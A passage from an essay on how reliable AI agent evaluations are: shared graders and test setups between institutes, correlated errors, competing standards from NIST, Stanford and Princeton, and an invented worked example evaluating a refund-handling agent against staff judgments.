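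Some of the close agreement is also misleading. On Korea's scenarios, the table shows almost identical results for Model C from Singapore and Korea, but the model met 89.7% of the individual correctness criteria in Singapore's runs and 74.2% in Korea's. Singapore left out eight of Model C's 60 runs because they hit the length limit. Counting those as complete failures would lower the 89.7% to 79%, so much of the gap may come from leaving them out.

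The institutes used the same grader, so comparing their results can't test whether it is accurate. Baek and colleagues had people review a tenth of the runs, and the reviewers agreed with the grader on 99% of criteria in Singapore and 96% in Korea. But a run has to meet every criterion, so small disagreements add up, and agreement on whole runs in Singapore's sample was lower, at 91.7%.

Sharing a test setup has a larger effect in the hacking tests that Seah and colleagues describe. The UK and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on common benchmarks, starting from the same setup. In one task, both models failed all ten attempts after the test environment couldn't reach an internet file that anyone could open in an ordinary browser. In another, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten. Any number of institutes could have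 used those tasks in that environment and agreed on scores that were too low.

Another part of the same exercise used two language models to grade agents' behaviour in nine languages. One disagreed with human graders in 15 to 36% of cases and the other in 23 to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, so people might well have failed a case that both models passed.

Errors that all teams share can make an average look much more precise than it is. Suppose each team's score has a shared error with a standard deviation of 4 points and a separate error, from the team's own choices, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Ten teams' scores would typically differ from their average by only about 3 points. Treating the scores as independent would give the average a standard error of about 1 point, when its actual standard error is about 4.

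Checking against a developer's published score has a similar weakness. The international network recommends it to detect when a provider is serving a faulty version of the model. That is sensible, but an evaluator who investigates only results that differ from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer.

### What counts as enough

Evaluators disagree about which of these checks an estimate has to pass. Miller, and NIST in much of its statistical work, aim for a suitably narrow interval for a defined population of tasks. NIST tried its uncertainty models on 22 language models and three benchmarks. A narrow interval is the easiest standard to verify, but a biased test can meet it.

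Stanford AIMS Lab puts more weight on a statistical model of latent ability that fits the results. It warns that a benchmark can be reliable on average but not for the AI models people care about most. For 100 equally hard tasks and abilities with a standard deviation of 1, the lab's formula gives a reliability of 0.96 for an AI model that scores 50% and 0.66 for one that scores 97%. A statistical model that fits well may still measure a different ability from the one the evaluator intended.

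People assessing dangerous capabilities tend to ask whether further elicitation still raises the score, as McFadyen and colleagues did with larger token budgets. Naam instead judges benchmarks by whether they predict success on the tasks companies give their agents. The first standard depends on how well the evaluators searched for ways to raise the score. The second usually can't be applied until people are already using the model, which is too late to inform the decision to release it.

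Others doubt that one standard can serve every purpose. NIST (2026) notes that requirements and evaluation methods vary significantly between fields, so the framework for assessing AI systems it announced in August is customisable. Princeton University researchers, commenting on an earlier NIST document, write that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone (*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). If its failures are independent, such an agent has only a 12% chance of completing 20 tasks without a failure.

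That earlier document, AI 800-2, is NIST's draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In the draft, NIST warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the test environment, and asks evaluators to qualify their claims. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026, and the international network's later guidance still cites the initial draft. That guidance excludes the interpretation of results, so it offers little help in deciding when the evidence is sufficient.

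The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective from accuracy. They use "reliability" to mean how dependable the agent is, rather than how repeatable the measurement is. This includes whether the agent behaves the same way each time, handles reworded requests and faulty tools, predicts when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe harm when it does. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Among models released from early 2024 to late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

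These properties can also need different amounts of checking. An accuracy score might be good enough to use even if a measure from the same runs of how well the agent predicts its own failures is not. An agent that confidently solves a task will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from *τ-bench*, nearly every agent's measured ability to predict its own failures improved.

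Tying the standard to one decision seems the best of these approaches, provided the evaluator sets the standard in advance. Otherwise the evaluator can too easily pick whichever standard the results meet. This approach works less well for public leaderboards, whose readers face many different decisions. There the evaluator can at least report each check separately and let readers apply their own thresholds.

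### An invented evaluation

In this invented example, the company with the refund requests wants to know what share of last quarter's requests its agent would handle to the satisfaction of experienced staff, in the company's own scaffold. The threshold is 70%, and the tolerance for the later checks is 5 points. The evaluators draw requests at random, grade the results with a language model, and plan to look at the results after every 100 requests, up to five times. They will stop when a 99% interval excludes 70%.

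After 200 requests the score is 77%. An ordinary 95% interval runs from 71% to 83% and would have ended the test, but the 99% interval starts at 69%. After 300 requests the score is 78%, with a 99% interval from 72% to 84%, and the evaluators stop. They then run the checks:

| Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the tasks | 79% and 77% | Passes |
| Same requests a month later | 77%; the change is between −4.3 and +2.3 points | Passes |
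| 300 newer requests | 76%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 81% | Above the threshold, but a fall of up to 9 points is possible |
| A different scaffold | 66% on the original requests | Fails |
| Outside team, with experienced staff as graders | Staff accept 69 of 100 randomly chosen results; the model had passed 78 | Fails |
| Predicting held-back results by type of request | Predicted 80% on 24 partial refunds; actual result 50% | Fails for partial refunds |

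The scaffold result rules out a general claim about the model, but it doesn't affect a company that will use only its own scaffold. The staff's verdicts matter far more, because the target was work that staff would accept. Correcting the automatic score by the 9-point difference gives an estimate of 69%, with a 95% interval from about 61% to 77%, so the decision that looked settled after 300 requests is open again.

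The evaluators can report that the agent, run in a named scaffold, passed 78% of last quarter's requests according to the automatic grader, and that the score was similar a month later. They should include the staff-based estimate alongside this score and say that the staff-based estimate doesn't establish whether the agent meets the 70% threshold. They should also warn that the agent did much worse than expected on partial refunds, although the sample was small.

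Running another 1,000 requests through the same automatic grader would narrow the staff-based interval only from about ±8 points to about ±7, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction. Asking staff to judge the other 200 results the agent has already produced would narrow it to about ±5.
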